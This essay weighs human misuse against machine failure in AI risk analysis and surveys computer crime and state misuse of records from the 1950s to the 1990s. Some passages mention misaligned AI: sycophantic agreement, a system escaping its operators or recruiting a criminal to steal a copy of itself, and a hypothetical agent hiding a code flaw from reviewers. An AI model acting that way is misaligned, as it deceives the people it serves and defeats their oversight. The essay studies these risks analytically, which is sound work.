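# Human misuse in AI risk analysis: what the history of computing shows and how much weight misuse should get

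## What counts as misuse, and how does it differ from machine failure?

Misuse of a computer is its use by a person or organisation that intends harm, or that knowingly wrongs others for gain. The second part covers thieves and fraudsters, who want money and may not care whether anybody suffers. Machine failure is harm that no person intended and that comes from a system's own faults or behaviour. People have used computers for fraud, theft, sabotage and surveillance since the 1950s, and computers have also caused much harm that nobody wanted. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises both problems, and an analyst of AI risk has to decide how much effort each deserves. The answer depends partly on where the line between them falls, which differs across the main published classifications.

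A voice-cloning scam is misuse, and a chatbot's wrong medical advice is machine failure. In the scam, a criminal feeds a recording of someone's voice to an AI tool, produces new speech in that voice, and rings a relative or colleague to ask for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In the medical case, a person asks a chatbot about a symptom, gets a confident but wrong answer, and acts on it. The same review cites a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Most of the vocabulary of risk analysis applies to these two cases, and harder cases come later.

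### Threat models, baselines and expected loss

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, how, to whom, and how badly. Threat modelling is common in computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Google DeepMind, describes how to do it for AI misuse. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks.) The analyst describes the threat actors and their motives, works out what the AI system would allow each of them to do, and writes realistic accounts of the most plausible routes to harm and the damage to expect from each.

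A threat actor is a person or group that might carry out misuse, and the analyst describes it by its aims, skills and resources. In the scam, the actor might be a fraudster with a small budget and no technical training. The route runs from a voice sample on social media, through a call in the cloned voice, to a bank transfer. The medical chatbot case has no threat actor, so its threat model runs from a fault in the system, through the wrong answer, to the user who trusts it.

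This difference affects how well the past predicts the future. The fraudster is an adaptive adversary, an opponent who changes target or method in response to defences. If banks start ringing customers back before large transfers, the fraudster can ask for smaller sums or target customers of another bank. By contrast, when a developer corrects a chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose, nobody tries to bring the error back.

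Risk, in its simplest form, is likelihood multiplied by harm. Over a year this becomes the expected annual loss: how often a harm occurs in a year multiplied by its average cost. For an attack, the frequency itself has two parts:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × average loss per success

An invented example illustrates the other terms. Suppose that fraudsters in one town make 1,000 impersonation calls a year without AI, that 1% of the calls succeed, and that each success costs the victim $2,000. The expected annual loss is $20,000. Analysts measure change against this baseline, which is the rate and size of a harm without AI (or before a given AI system). Now suppose the fraudsters start using a voice-cloning tool. They make 3,000 calls a year, 2% succeed, and the cost per victim stays the same, so the expected annual loss rises to $120,000. Uplift is the increase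 that AI gives to an attacker's number of attempts, chance of success or harm done. In this example, the number of attempts tripled and the success rate doubled.

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. For this first cloning tool, it is $100,000 a year. A second tool of the same quality, released when the fraudsters already have the first, adds close to nothing, even though criminals may use it every day. Shah and colleagues make the same comparison in their capability thresholds, the levels at which a developer should add protections. A model reaches a threshold when access to it would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools.

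Real evidence seldom covers every term. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. That result helps estimate the chance of success, but not how many calls criminals make, and a listener in an experiment is not in the position of a parent who hears a child begging for bail money. The 19% figure for medical questions has a similar gap. It measures how often answers were potentially harmful, not how often people were injured, and it has no baseline for what the same people would have found with a search engine or heard from a hurried doctor.

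The average loss can mislead too. Many kinds of harm have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total loss. If 99 families lose $2,000 each and one company loses $5 million, the company accounts for 96% of the money. An analyst whose records ended the year before the company's loss would have missed almost all of the risk.

### Mistakes, misalignment and structural risk

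Machine failure covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and mistakes, which are harmful errors with no such aim behind them. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by what the system "knows", in a very broad sense of the word. They call a harm misalignment if the reason for it is intrinsic, meaning a factor present in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse, and a mistake if the reason lies in outside circumstances the system had no information about. Their example of a mistake is an AI telling a normally funny joke about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral.

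By this test, the wrong medical advice could be a mistake or misalignment, and the patient cannot tell which. A chatbot makes a mistake if it recommends a drug without access to the record of the patient's allergy. If it confirms the user's own wrong diagnosis because the people who rated its answers during training preferred agreement, that is sycophancy, which Shah and colleagues list as an example of misalignment. Their category is also wider than the phrase "pursuing aims" suggests, since it includes statistical bias in loan decisions, where it is a stretch to say the system has an aim.

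They separate mistakes from misalignment because the remedies differ. A mistake involves no adversary, so they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to work about as well as it does for human error. They judge mistakes much less likely than misuse or misalignment to significantly harm humanity, and they set mistakes aside. They treat a misaligned system as an adversary, much as a security team treats an untrusted employee. On this view, a seriously misaligned AI is like a fraudster in that it may respond to defences by working around them.

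Solving misalignment does not prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that there is a tradeoff between reducing the two risks, and that many current alignment techniques, which aim to make a system follow human intentions, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that the tradeoff is avoidable in principle, because some approaches to alignment would not increase misuse risk.

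Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system that is doing harm. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This outcome can have more than one cause. A misaligned system might escape its operators, or a person might set a system loose on purpose.

Some harms cannot be traced to a single misuser or a single faulty machine. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe distinguished accident, misuse and structure, by which they meant the social setting in which people build and use the technology. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, cite that work for their category of structural risks. These are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety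 controls. For example, if cloned voices became so common that people stopped believing any phone call, each fraudster would have contributed a little to that loss of trust, and arresting any one of them would not restore it.

### Four classifications and three cases

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their systemic risks are those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm. Shah and colleagues group risks by the defence each needs, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

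Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, worked in the opposite direction, from events to categories. She drew on more than 200 recorded incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and then checked the result against a random sample of 200. Three of her six mechanisms are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose
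- misuse, where a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions
- attacks on AI systems, where an outsider causes harm by breaking into or manipulating a system

Three are unintentional:

- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias
- failures of human oversight, where the person who should catch the system's error lets it through
- integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it

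The fourth scheme is the causal taxonomy from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It has three separate fields: the entity that is the main cause (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). It has no list of mechanisms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, applies this taxonomy to its incidents.

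Three cases show the differences: the two running cases and a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs of people into sexual images without their consent.

| | Voice-cloning scam | Wrong medical advice | "Nudify" app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake or misalignment, depending on the reason for the error | Misuse if the app runs on another developer's model against that developer's wishes; otherwise no clear place |
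| Hoffmann | Misuse, or harm by design if someone built the tool for fraud | AI failure, with a failure of human oversight if a clinician passed the advice on | Harm by design |
| AI Incident Database (MIT taxonomy) | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human or AI, intentional, after deployment |

The scam is easy to classify, although Hoffmann notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a criminal misused an ordinary model or had one made for the purpose. The app and loss of control have no settled category. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, while Shah and colleagues divide it among three areas: misuse if someone causes it deliberately, misalignment if the system escapes control without anyone intending it, and structural risk if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control. Counting headings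 to measure how much attention misuse receives would therefore give different results for the two documents, even where both describe the same scenario. Both groups warn that their categories overlap and leave things out, and Shah and colleagues add that a single scenario can combine several areas, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself.

### Whose intent counts

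The trouble with the app arises because Shah and colleagues count harm as misuse only if the user intends it "against the intent of the developer". This condition suits a company deciding how to guard its own models, but it suits a general analysis of risk much less well because it leaves out developers who build harmful products, firms that turn their own systems against customers or competitors, and states that commission tools of repression. An older definition from Brundage and colleagues (2018), which Shah and colleagues quote, has no such condition and covers any individual or organisation that deploys AI to undermine another's security.

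Hoffmann keeps the narrow meaning of misuse and puts the remaining cases in a separate category, harm by design. Her examples include nudify apps and online marketplaces, such as Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, that are accused of rigging their search and recommendation systems to favour their own goods. She also includes military targeting systems, some of which armed forces may use lawfully against combatants. Intended harm is therefore not always wrongful, and an analyst who adds up deliberate harm should state whether the total includes lawful warfare. For the other cases, the broad definition of misuse at the start of this section is safer for weighing human intent against machine fault, because a company that uses its own software to cheat customers does so on purpose.

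Intent is also a matter of degree. Hoffmann places negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between accidents and planned crimes. A scheduling system at Starbucks cut costs by giving staff unpredictable hours at short notice. She classes this as integration harm because the company probably did not deploy the system to cause hardship. Whether such a company knowingly wronged its workers for gain depends on what its managers knew, which outsiders rarely find out. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, she assumes the harm was unintentional. That rule is reasonable for a researcher who cannot read company emails, but it lowers any estimate of how much harm is deliberate.

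Whether AI caused a harm and whether anyone intended it are separate questions, although discussions of AI risk often conflate them. A person can cause harm without meaning to, for instance by choosing poor training data, and an AI system can be the immediate cause of harm that somebody planned, as when a developer programs it to deceive. In the AI Incident Database, an automated process labelled AI as the main cause of 699 of 988 incidents. It labelled only 560 of the 988 as unintentional and 12 as "other", so at least 127 incidents were labelled both caused by AI and intentional.

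In the MIT taxonomy, a harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the definition doesn't specify whose goal. Suppose an AI agent hides a flaw in its code from reviewers because training has taught it to get code approved by any means. One labeller could mark the incident intentional because the deception served the system's goal, and another could mark it unintentional because no person wanted it. A count of "intentional" incidents may therefore include some misalignment as well as misuse.

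## What did early computer crime look like?

Many of the figures on computer crime that reached Congress and the newspapers in the 1970s came from one collection of cases. Donn Parker, a former programmer, began it around 1970 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, with money from the US National Science Foundation. By December 1975 he had about 375 cases, the oldest dating from 1958, and in *Computer Abuse Perpetrators and Vulnerabilities of Computer Systems* (1975) he sorted them by the weakness each offender exploited.

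Parker defined computer abuse as an intentional act in which a victim lost, or could have lost, something and a perpetrator gained, or could have gained. This is close to the broad meaning of misuse, but it requires a possible gain, which someone who smashes a machine in anger doesn't obviously have. The file still includes several such cases. Nycum (1977), in *Legal Problems of Computer Abuse*, drew on the same study but joined the two halves of the definition with "and/or", so that it covers these cases. Both definitions exclude accidents, so comparing deliberate with accidental losses requires other evidence, such as the breakdown of losses by Robert Courtney of IBM.

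### What Parker found

Most large computers of the period worked in batches. Clerks typed data from paper forms onto punched cards or magnetic tape, operators loaded the cards or tape and ran a program, and a printer produced cheques, invoices or reports for other clerks to send out. Parker identified one main weakness in each of 362 of the 375 cases and could not classify the other 13.

| Main weakness | Cases | Example from Parker's file |
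|---|---|---|
| Manual handling of input and output | 147 | A keypunch operator in Stockholm made 86 false payroll vouchers and cashed them at small post offices |
| Physical access to the computer | 46 | An operator broke into a rival firm's computer centre and set fire to it with ten gallons of gasoline |
| Operating procedures | 43 | A printer operator took money to make an extra copy of bidding reports for industrial espionage |
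| Business ethics | 41 | An ex-convict sent fake computer printouts to possible investors in a phony bank |
| Control of programs | 33 | The manager of a bank's computer centre changed a program to credit service charges to himself and a friend |
| Operating systems | 24 | Students suppressed the charges to their own accounts |
| Impersonation of time-sharing users | 19 | School students found a user's passwords on discarded printouts |
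| Magnetic tape storage | 9 | Theft, destruction or erasure of tapes |

The 147 cases of manual handling make up 41% of the total. Parker's explanation was that money and records were easiest to reach before they entered the computer and after they left it. One bank clerk stole cheques as they passed through his department. For each stolen cheque, he wrote one of his own for the same amount from one of his accounts and paid it into another. When his own cheque came up for processing, he destroyed it and put the stolen one in its place. The totals still matched, and the bank credited the second account without debiting the first. He took $7,200 this way without changing any programs.

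Only 24 cases involved a weakness in an operating system, the software that runs the machine and keeps users' work separate. All 24 occurred on time-sharing services, which let many people use one computer at the same time through terminals. Most offenders were students on university systems, who wanted free computer time or were making mischief.

The gap between 147 and 24 depends partly on what victims noticed and reported. A false voucher leaves paper for an auditor to find, whereas someone who copies a file through a terminal may leave no trace. Parker suspected that the use of other people's passwords was so common that few victims reported it. Technical attacks therefore probably made up a larger share of all computer crime than of the cases he recorded.

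He or his colleagues also interviewed 17 offenders from 15 cases, some for more than 20 hours and six only briefly by telephone. The median age was 25. Seven were managers and five were experienced professionals. All but one acted in the course of their jobs, and 11 violated a position of trust. Twelve thought it was immoral to harm people but excusable to harm organisations. Fifteen described the act as a game against the computer and its owner. Nine were convicted of felonies, four faced no action, and one got a job from the victim.

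Eight of Parker's 15 cases produced total gains of $4 million, an average of $500,000. That average is a poor guide to ordinary computer crime because gains across all 15 cases ranged from $1,400 to $1.5 million, and Parker chose whom to interview partly by how notorious the case was, how novel the method was and how easily he could arrange a meeting.

### Two frauds, step by step

The largest fraud of the period needed little technical skill. The Equity Funding Corporation of America used a computer to create records of some 64,000 life insurance policies for customers who did not exist. It then sold the policies to reinsurers, companies that take over policies from other insurers. The invented customers paid no premiums, so the company needed new money to keep earlier buyers satisfied. *Computer Crime* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1986), a study for Congress, describes the scheme as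 a pyramid in which new investors' funds paid off old ones. The fraud came to light in 1973 and led to 22 convictions on federal charges and at least 50 major lawsuits.

The computer let staff forge policies in large numbers and made the fraud look routine. They could have forged a few policies on paper, but forging 64,000 that way would have taken far more labor. The Office of Technology Assessment found no sophisticated manipulation of the machine, and writers at the time disputed whether this was a computer crime. Nobody broke in, and the people who ran the fraud were entitled to decide how the company used its computer.

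Total losses depend heavily on whether Equity Funding is counted. Nycum put the losses from all other cases in the file at over $100 million by August 1977, and the loss from Equity Funding alone at over $2 billion. On those figures, one fraud accounts for about 95% of the money, an extremely heavy tail. But the $2 billion may overstate the loss. The Office of Technology Assessment gave $2.1 billion as the amount of the fictitious policies. If that was their face value, the sum payable when the insured person dies, the buyers lost much less.

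A smaller fraud at the Flagler Dog Track in Florida did depend on interfering with a computer. The track used two identical machines to calculate the payoffs on trifecta bets, in which the bettor names the first three finishers. The calculation was slow, and races often ended before it was done. An accomplice passed the race result to the computer room. The operator stopped one machine, subtracted a number from the count of losing tickets in its memory, added it to the count of winning tickets, and restarted the machine. The gang later printed that many winning tickets and cashed them the next day.

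As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people with winning tickets share $10,000, so each should get $100. If the gang adds 25 false winners, each share falls to $80 and the gang takes $2,000. The track still pays out the correct total, so it loses nothing, and the real winners can't tell that they should have received more. The second computer was there to catch this kind of fraud, but the gang threw away its report and handed in the altered one. Investigators thought the scheme could not have worked without lax auditing.

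### How far to trust the file

In *Manual for Investigation of Computer-Related Incidents of Intentionally Caused Losses*, Parker (1973) wanted investigators to look for cases first in newspapers, trade journals, police records and court records, and then to telephone the people involved. He thought press reports were usually inaccurate. Investigators had to treat a case known only from the press as unverified until they had direct contact with a reliable source, such as a participant or a witness. He warned that most organisations would deny having been victims, although they would often talk about their competitors' misfortunes, and that banks were especially reluctant.

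His most thorough critic was John Taber, a systems programmer at IBM. Taber (1978), in *On Computer Crime (Senate Bill S. 240)*, attacked both the file and a bill in Congress that relied on such figures. (The journal volume is dated 1978, but the bill dates from January 1979.) Using SRI's own reports, Taber counted 381 cases in the file up to 1975, of which only 77 were verified. He read more than 70 of the later cases and found mostly newspaper cuttings. In one, reporters had valued stolen time on a supercomputer in the "billions", but the thieves had used a much smaller machine to keep an inventory of stolen electronic equipment, and the time was worth less than $2,000.

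Some reported computer crimes probably never happened. Parker's 1975 list includes a programmer at a mail order company who diverted fractions of pennies to an invented salesman called Zwana, whose name put him last in the accounts. The marketing department exposed the scheme after three years when it picked the first and last names in the accounts for a publicity event. Taber had come across the same story elsewhere, with a bank-style customer account in the name of Zzwicke, and classed it as folklore. Parker himself reported that two verified cases turned out to be fictitious.

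Taber's best argument concerned the money. A government-wide review by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the federal government, had found 69 computer crimes against federal agencies, later corrected to 66. The average loss was $44,000 and the median $6,749. SRI's average was $450,000, ten times higher, and Taber thought the reason was that newspapers print only the big cases. He also looked at a widely quoted estimate of $300 million a year, which he traced, as a probable source, to a calculation in one of Parker's books. It assumed 100 reported cases a year, that these were 15% of all cases, and an average loss of $450,000:

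100 ÷ 0.15 × $450,000 = $300 million

The same calculation gives about $29 million with the General Accounting Office's average of $44,000 instead of SRI's. That average may be too low for the economy as a whole, because federal agencies are not banks. The estimate also depends on the 15%, which was a guess that nobody had good evidence for.

Parker claimed less for the file than others did. In testimony in 1979, when it had grown to 670 cases, he called it biased and incomplete, and said that it gave only a lower bound on the problem. Taber rightly replied that it wasn't even a lower bound, which has to consist of real cases with real losses. Nycum reported that investigators had verified about half of more than 500 cases by 1977, which is an improvement, but her loss figures are inconsistent. She gave an average of $5 million a year over eleven years, which comes to $55 million, but also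 a total of over $100 million.

Taber himself belonged to the profession that the bill threatened, and he was less strict with figures that suited him. He dismissed computer crime as trivial beside the $40 billion lost to white-collar crime in 1974, but that figure came from the same Chamber of Commerce handbook as the $100 million estimate for computer crime, which he listed among the questionable ones. He also accepted a central part of the picture, that the culprit was usually a data entry clerk or a manager and seldom a programmer. His *A Survey of Computer Crime Studies* followed in 1980. The file is good evidence of how people committed computer crimes and fairly good evidence that employees committed most of the known ones, but it is poor evidence of how many crimes there were or what they cost.

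In Britain the Audit Commission, a public-sector audit body, surveyed organisations about computer fraud and abuse. Analysts can work out a rate from a survey because they know how many organisations answered, which they can't do with a pile of cuttings. A survey also picks up small frauds that no newspaper would print. But it still depends on victims who have noticed the fraud and are willing to admit it, which was the difficulty Parker had with the banks.

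### The first computer crime laws

Prosecutors in the 1970s had to fit computer cases into laws on theft, fraud and damage to property. Most fitted, because most were ordinary embezzlement or fraud. Nycum noted that losses came more often from false data put into a correctly working computer than from tampering with the computer's own processes. A few cases did not fit these laws. At one life insurance company, a central computer rang the branch terminals each evening and collected the day's transactions from their tapes. Maintenance engineers with a grudge learned to imitate the signal. They rang branches from public telephones and set the tapes running early, so the terminals could not respond when the real call came. The company lost thousands of dollars, but nothing tangible had broken. The district attorney of Westchester County, New York, found only one law that applied, a ban on obscene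 or harassing telephone calls.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal bill in 1977 and again in 1979 that would have allowed up to 15 years in prison for unauthorised use of a computer. Taber objected that the bill covered a programmer who played tic-tac-toe on an employer's machine, and that its definition of a computer included pocket calculators. He also argued that prosecutors had won a conviction under existing law in every known case of real crime. The bill failed, partly because members of Congress worried that it extended federal power too far.

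The case for a federal computer crime law did not rest on good statistics. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a 1982 hearing at which Roger Olsen of the Justice Department said that statistics on computer crime did not exist and that he could not claim a law was clearly needed. He still favoured one as a precaution. After asking supervisors in its 59 field offices, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had estimated that the offices opened fewer than 100 cases involving computers in a year. Olsen's examples were more persuasive than the totals. In one, the owner of a computer company stole software from his former employer by dialling into its system. He made about 50 calls, and federal prosecutors could act only because two of them had crossed a state line.

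Florida passed a computer crime law in 1978, and 45 states had one by late 1985. In 1984 Congress passed a narrow federal Act that made it a felony to access classified information on a computer without authorisation, and a misdemeanour to access the computerised information of the federal government or financial institutions without authorisation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 also covered fraud and damage through unauthorised access to a wider set of computers, including some crimes across state lines. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 followed a failed prosecution of two men who had broken into Prestel, an information service run by British Telecom. The Act made unauthorised access an offence in itself, with heavier penalties for access with intent to commit a further crime and for unauthorised changes to data.

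Most of these offences centre on access without permission. Parker's typical offender typed a false figure at his own desk, where he already had permission to be, and the old fraud laws covered him well enough. The new laws filled a gap that mattered more in cases against outsiders.

### From insiders to outsiders

In the early 1970s, an outsider usually had to get into the building to use a computer. The Harvard Crimson (1984) observed that ten years earlier only people who could enter a terminal room could use most computers, but that by 1984 anyone with a cheap personal computer and a modem (a device that connects computers by telephone) could try to get into them. The FBI's William Bayse told the 1982 hearing that forecasters expected about five million home computers by 1985. He also expected organisations to put more terminals in more offices and link their machines into networks across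 the country.

In the expected loss formula, networks mainly increased the number of attempts. A dishonest clerk can rob one employer, who has a short list of suspects, while a teenager with a modem can call hundreds of computers and lose nothing when most of the calls fail. Some attempts will succeed even if each has only a tiny chance, and the intruder may be in a country whose police have no interest in the case.

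Operating-system and impersonation cases make up 43 of the 362 cases in Parker's file, or 12%. In one of them, a 15-year-old London schoolboy took over a commercial time-sharing system. In the early 1980s young hobbyists got into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, and the publicity helped push Congress to act. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the press had exaggerated the danger. Many of the intrusions did little damage, and some of the large loss estimates included the cost of security measures that the owners should already have had. In 1986 nearly all experts agreed that employees with authorised access did far more harm than outsiders, although the Office expected the outside threat to grow as more computers joined networks.

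Later in the decade Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, traced an intruder to Germany. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was paying the man, Markus Hess, to look for American military secrets. According to an account from the Computer Crime Problems Research Center, the case shows that police cannot judge how serious an intrusion is by the victim's financial loss. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, showed how far one outsider's code could spread.

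These cases show that far more people could attack a given computer in 1990 than in 1975, and that some of them had different aims from a dishonest clerk's. They don't show that outsiders had come to cause more damage than insiders. The legal survey *Computer Crimes*, written after the federal law of 1984, cites experts who believed that disgruntled or greedy employees had caused far more.

### What an analyst of 1975 would have expected of 1995

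An analyst who relied on Parker's file in 1975 would probably have adopted his priorities. Parker ranked protecting data during manual handling first "by far", followed by physical access, operating procedures, business ethics and the control of programs. He ranked keeping unauthorised users out of time-sharing systems sixth of seven, although he called it a growing problem.

Much of this would still have applied twenty years later, because the methods of deceiving people changed less than the machines. Companies still had resentful employees and careless auditors in 1995. Parker described offenders who guessed obvious passwords or talked users into revealing them. In a French case from 1974, a man who was forging cash cards telephoned the cardholders, posed as a bank official and asked for their secret numbers so that the bank could issue new ones. Fraudsters today use the same trick with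 cloned voices, which make the impersonation more convincing.

The order of priorities would have been out of date by 1995. Many organisations had connected their computers to the internet, so remote access no longer belonged near the bottom of the list. An analyst who measured harm by money stolen would also have given too little weight to spying and to disruption for its own sake.

Parker made one explicit forecast, which he called a conjecture. Abuse clustered where people handled data by hand, so it might decline as machines took over that work, regardless of security measures. This assumes that offenders keep to one method, but thieves could learn to use the terminal when punched cards disappeared. Still, the forecast was about how often abuse happens, and without a reliable baseline nobody can show that the rate per computer or per transaction went up. Parker still held a version of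 it twenty years later. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography *Donn B. Parker*, which includes a text from 1995, he believed that computers, networks and better security were making losses rarer than ever for businesses and their customers, while the loss per case was rising dramatically.

If he was right, an analyst who had planned for many small frauds by clerks would have focused on the wrong part of the distribution. The same biography lists methods that he thought still lacked effective controls, including viruses, worms and Trojan horses. His 1975 file contains an early Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. A student wrote a program that imitated the operating system, recorded the account number of anyone who tried to log in, and then reported that the system was unavailable.

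## How have states and companies misused the systems they run?

Crime statistics leave out most misuse by the states and companies that own or lawfully operate the computers. Most victims in Parker's file owned the computer or employed the offender, and could complain to the police. People usually can't do that when their own government uses its records against them, because its actions may be legal, and if they aren't, the officials who would record the offence work for the same government. The evidence therefore comes from historians, congressional inquiries, auditors and leaks, and consists of well-documented cases with no reliable total.

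### Population registers and the census

The worst cases involved paper forms and cards, before electronic computers. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistical office, described a new population register that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave". He wanted it to simplify municipal administration and help social research. Germany invaded in 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who now ran the register, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. The occupiers used these registers and the matching identity cards to find people and deport them to the death camps.

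The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson have done much of the research on such cases. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), they list ten, six of them connected with the Holocaust. They report that 73% of Dutch Jews died, against 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. These gaps do not measure the effect of the register, because the countries also differed in other ways, such as how the Germans governed them. Better evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, although they had fewer friends and relatives to hide them. Seltzer and Anderson attribute this to most refugees having avoided registration. People who had already fled once may also have been quicker to hide, which could explain some of the difference.

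In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration in Rwanda used a register to help fix who counted as Hutu and who as Tutsi. The system outlived colonial rule, and in April 1994 local offices were still sending the capital monthly population figures and lists of births, deaths and moves, all classified by ethnicity. The organisers of the genocide used this information to plan and carry out killings, though historians have yet to work out in detail how.

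The American case involved a democracy and a respected statistical agency. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau published the first of several sets of tables on people of Japanese ancestry, drawn from the race question in the 1940 census. It then gave the military counts for small districts and maps showing how many people of Japanese ancestry lived on each city block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with their removal. The government interned about 120,000 of them, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation. The block maps named nobody, but a patrol could use them to decide where to search. Seltzer and Anderson call such fine-grained data mesodata, as distinct from microdata, which identify individuals.

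In August 1943, the Treasury Secretary asked the US Census Bureau for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the Bureau gave them to the Secret Service seven days later, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The stated reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, made 17 months earlier by a man who was by then in hospital with schizophrenia. For decades the Bureau denied that it had handed over data on individuals. According to Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, it had even advertised its good faith since the 1960 census with a story that it had refused to give the War Department names in 1942. Seltzer and Anderson later found the memos that recorded the 1943 disclosure. Fordham University, Seltzer's employer, notes that the Bureau had collected the names under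 a pledge of confidentiality. The Bureau also gave the FBI information about other people.

The memos prove the existence of only one list, which covered one city. Seltzer thought the bureaucracy must have done the same thing before to answer so fast, which is a reasonable but unproven suspicion. The memos also don't show whether the Secret Service watched anybody on the list.

In the twentieth-century cases, Seltzer and Anderson found that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal explained more of the officials' conduct than ideology, patriotism and fear did, though they warn that their cases may not be representative. Dedrick and Lentz were skilled and well-regarded technicians, so a threat model that covers only fanatics would leave them both out.

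### Telegrams, tax files and Social Security records

Three American telegraph companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of many international telegrams from August 1945 to May 1975. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in the mid-1970s, made the arrangement public. The original targets were foreign. In the early 1960s, two of the companies began storing messages on magnetic tape, which the NSA could search by computer. Around the same time, the agency started putting the names of American citizens on a "watch list". It passed the messages it selected to the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and the federal narcotics bureau. It removed the Americans' names from the list in 1973.

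Computers sorted the traffic, but people still had to read it. The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the last two years of the programme. At one minute each, that is 2,500 hours of reading a month, or full-time work for about 16 people.

The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed to examine the CIA's activities inside the United States, noted that Congress had expressly denied the agency police powers and internal security functions. The CIA nevertheless ran Operation CHAOS, a search for foreign influence on the antiwar movement, and built a computer index with the names of more than 300,000 people and organisations. *The New York Times* revealed the CIA's domestic spying to the public in December 1974.

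Officials also misused state records for personal reasons. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had a computer system that let its staff look up and adjust taxpayers' accounts. In August 1993 Senator John Glenn disclosed that employees had been looking people up for no work reason. The Los Angeles Times' *IRS Alleges Worker Fraud and Snooping* reported that the agency had investigated 369 people in its Southeast region, rank-and-file staff who handled mail and answered the telephone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's handbook *An Introduction to Computer Security* reports that 5% of employees in one region had browsed the records of friends, relatives and celebrities. Some used what they found to create fraudulent refunds, but many were just curious.

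*IRS Information Systems* (1993), a General Accounting Office report, blamed weak controls at the IRS, which had not limited access to those who needed it and had not adequately monitored thousands of employees who could read and change files. The Social Security Administration had a similar weakness. In 1992 the Justice Department announced the arrest of more than two dozen people for buying and selling information from Social Security files, and auditors learned that the agency's employees had unrestricted access to over 130 million employment records.

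The IRS did punish staff for browsing, though often lightly. The IRS (1997) reported to Congress 2,020 confirmed cases in the fiscal years 1994 to 1996. The employee received counselling in 895 of them (44%) and left the agency in 246 (12%). A law of August 1997 made deliberate browsing a crime, with up to a year in prison. GAO's *Confidentiality of Tax Data* (1999) reports that investigators then received 5,468 leads in 14 months. Most came from a program that compared the first six letters of surnames, so it would flag an employee called Richards who opened the file of a stranger called Richardson. Investigators passed on 338 leads for full investigation. By January 1999 the IRS had closed 36 cases under the new law and found deliberate browsing in 15. Federal prosecutors had declined to prosecute all but one of the proven cases sent to them.

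The fall from hundreds of confirmed cases a year to 15 is weak evidence that the law worked, because the figures aren't comparable. Many cases were still open, and the IRS hardly monitored about 130 other systems that held taxpayer data. Snooping also continued. NSTP, a society of American tax professionals, summarises a later GAO review in which deliberate snooping made up more than a quarter of the IRS's internal data breaches over ten years.

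### Pegasus

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells the spyware Pegasus to governments for use against terrorists and serious criminals. The program takes over a phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious text messages. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which traced them to NSO's software.

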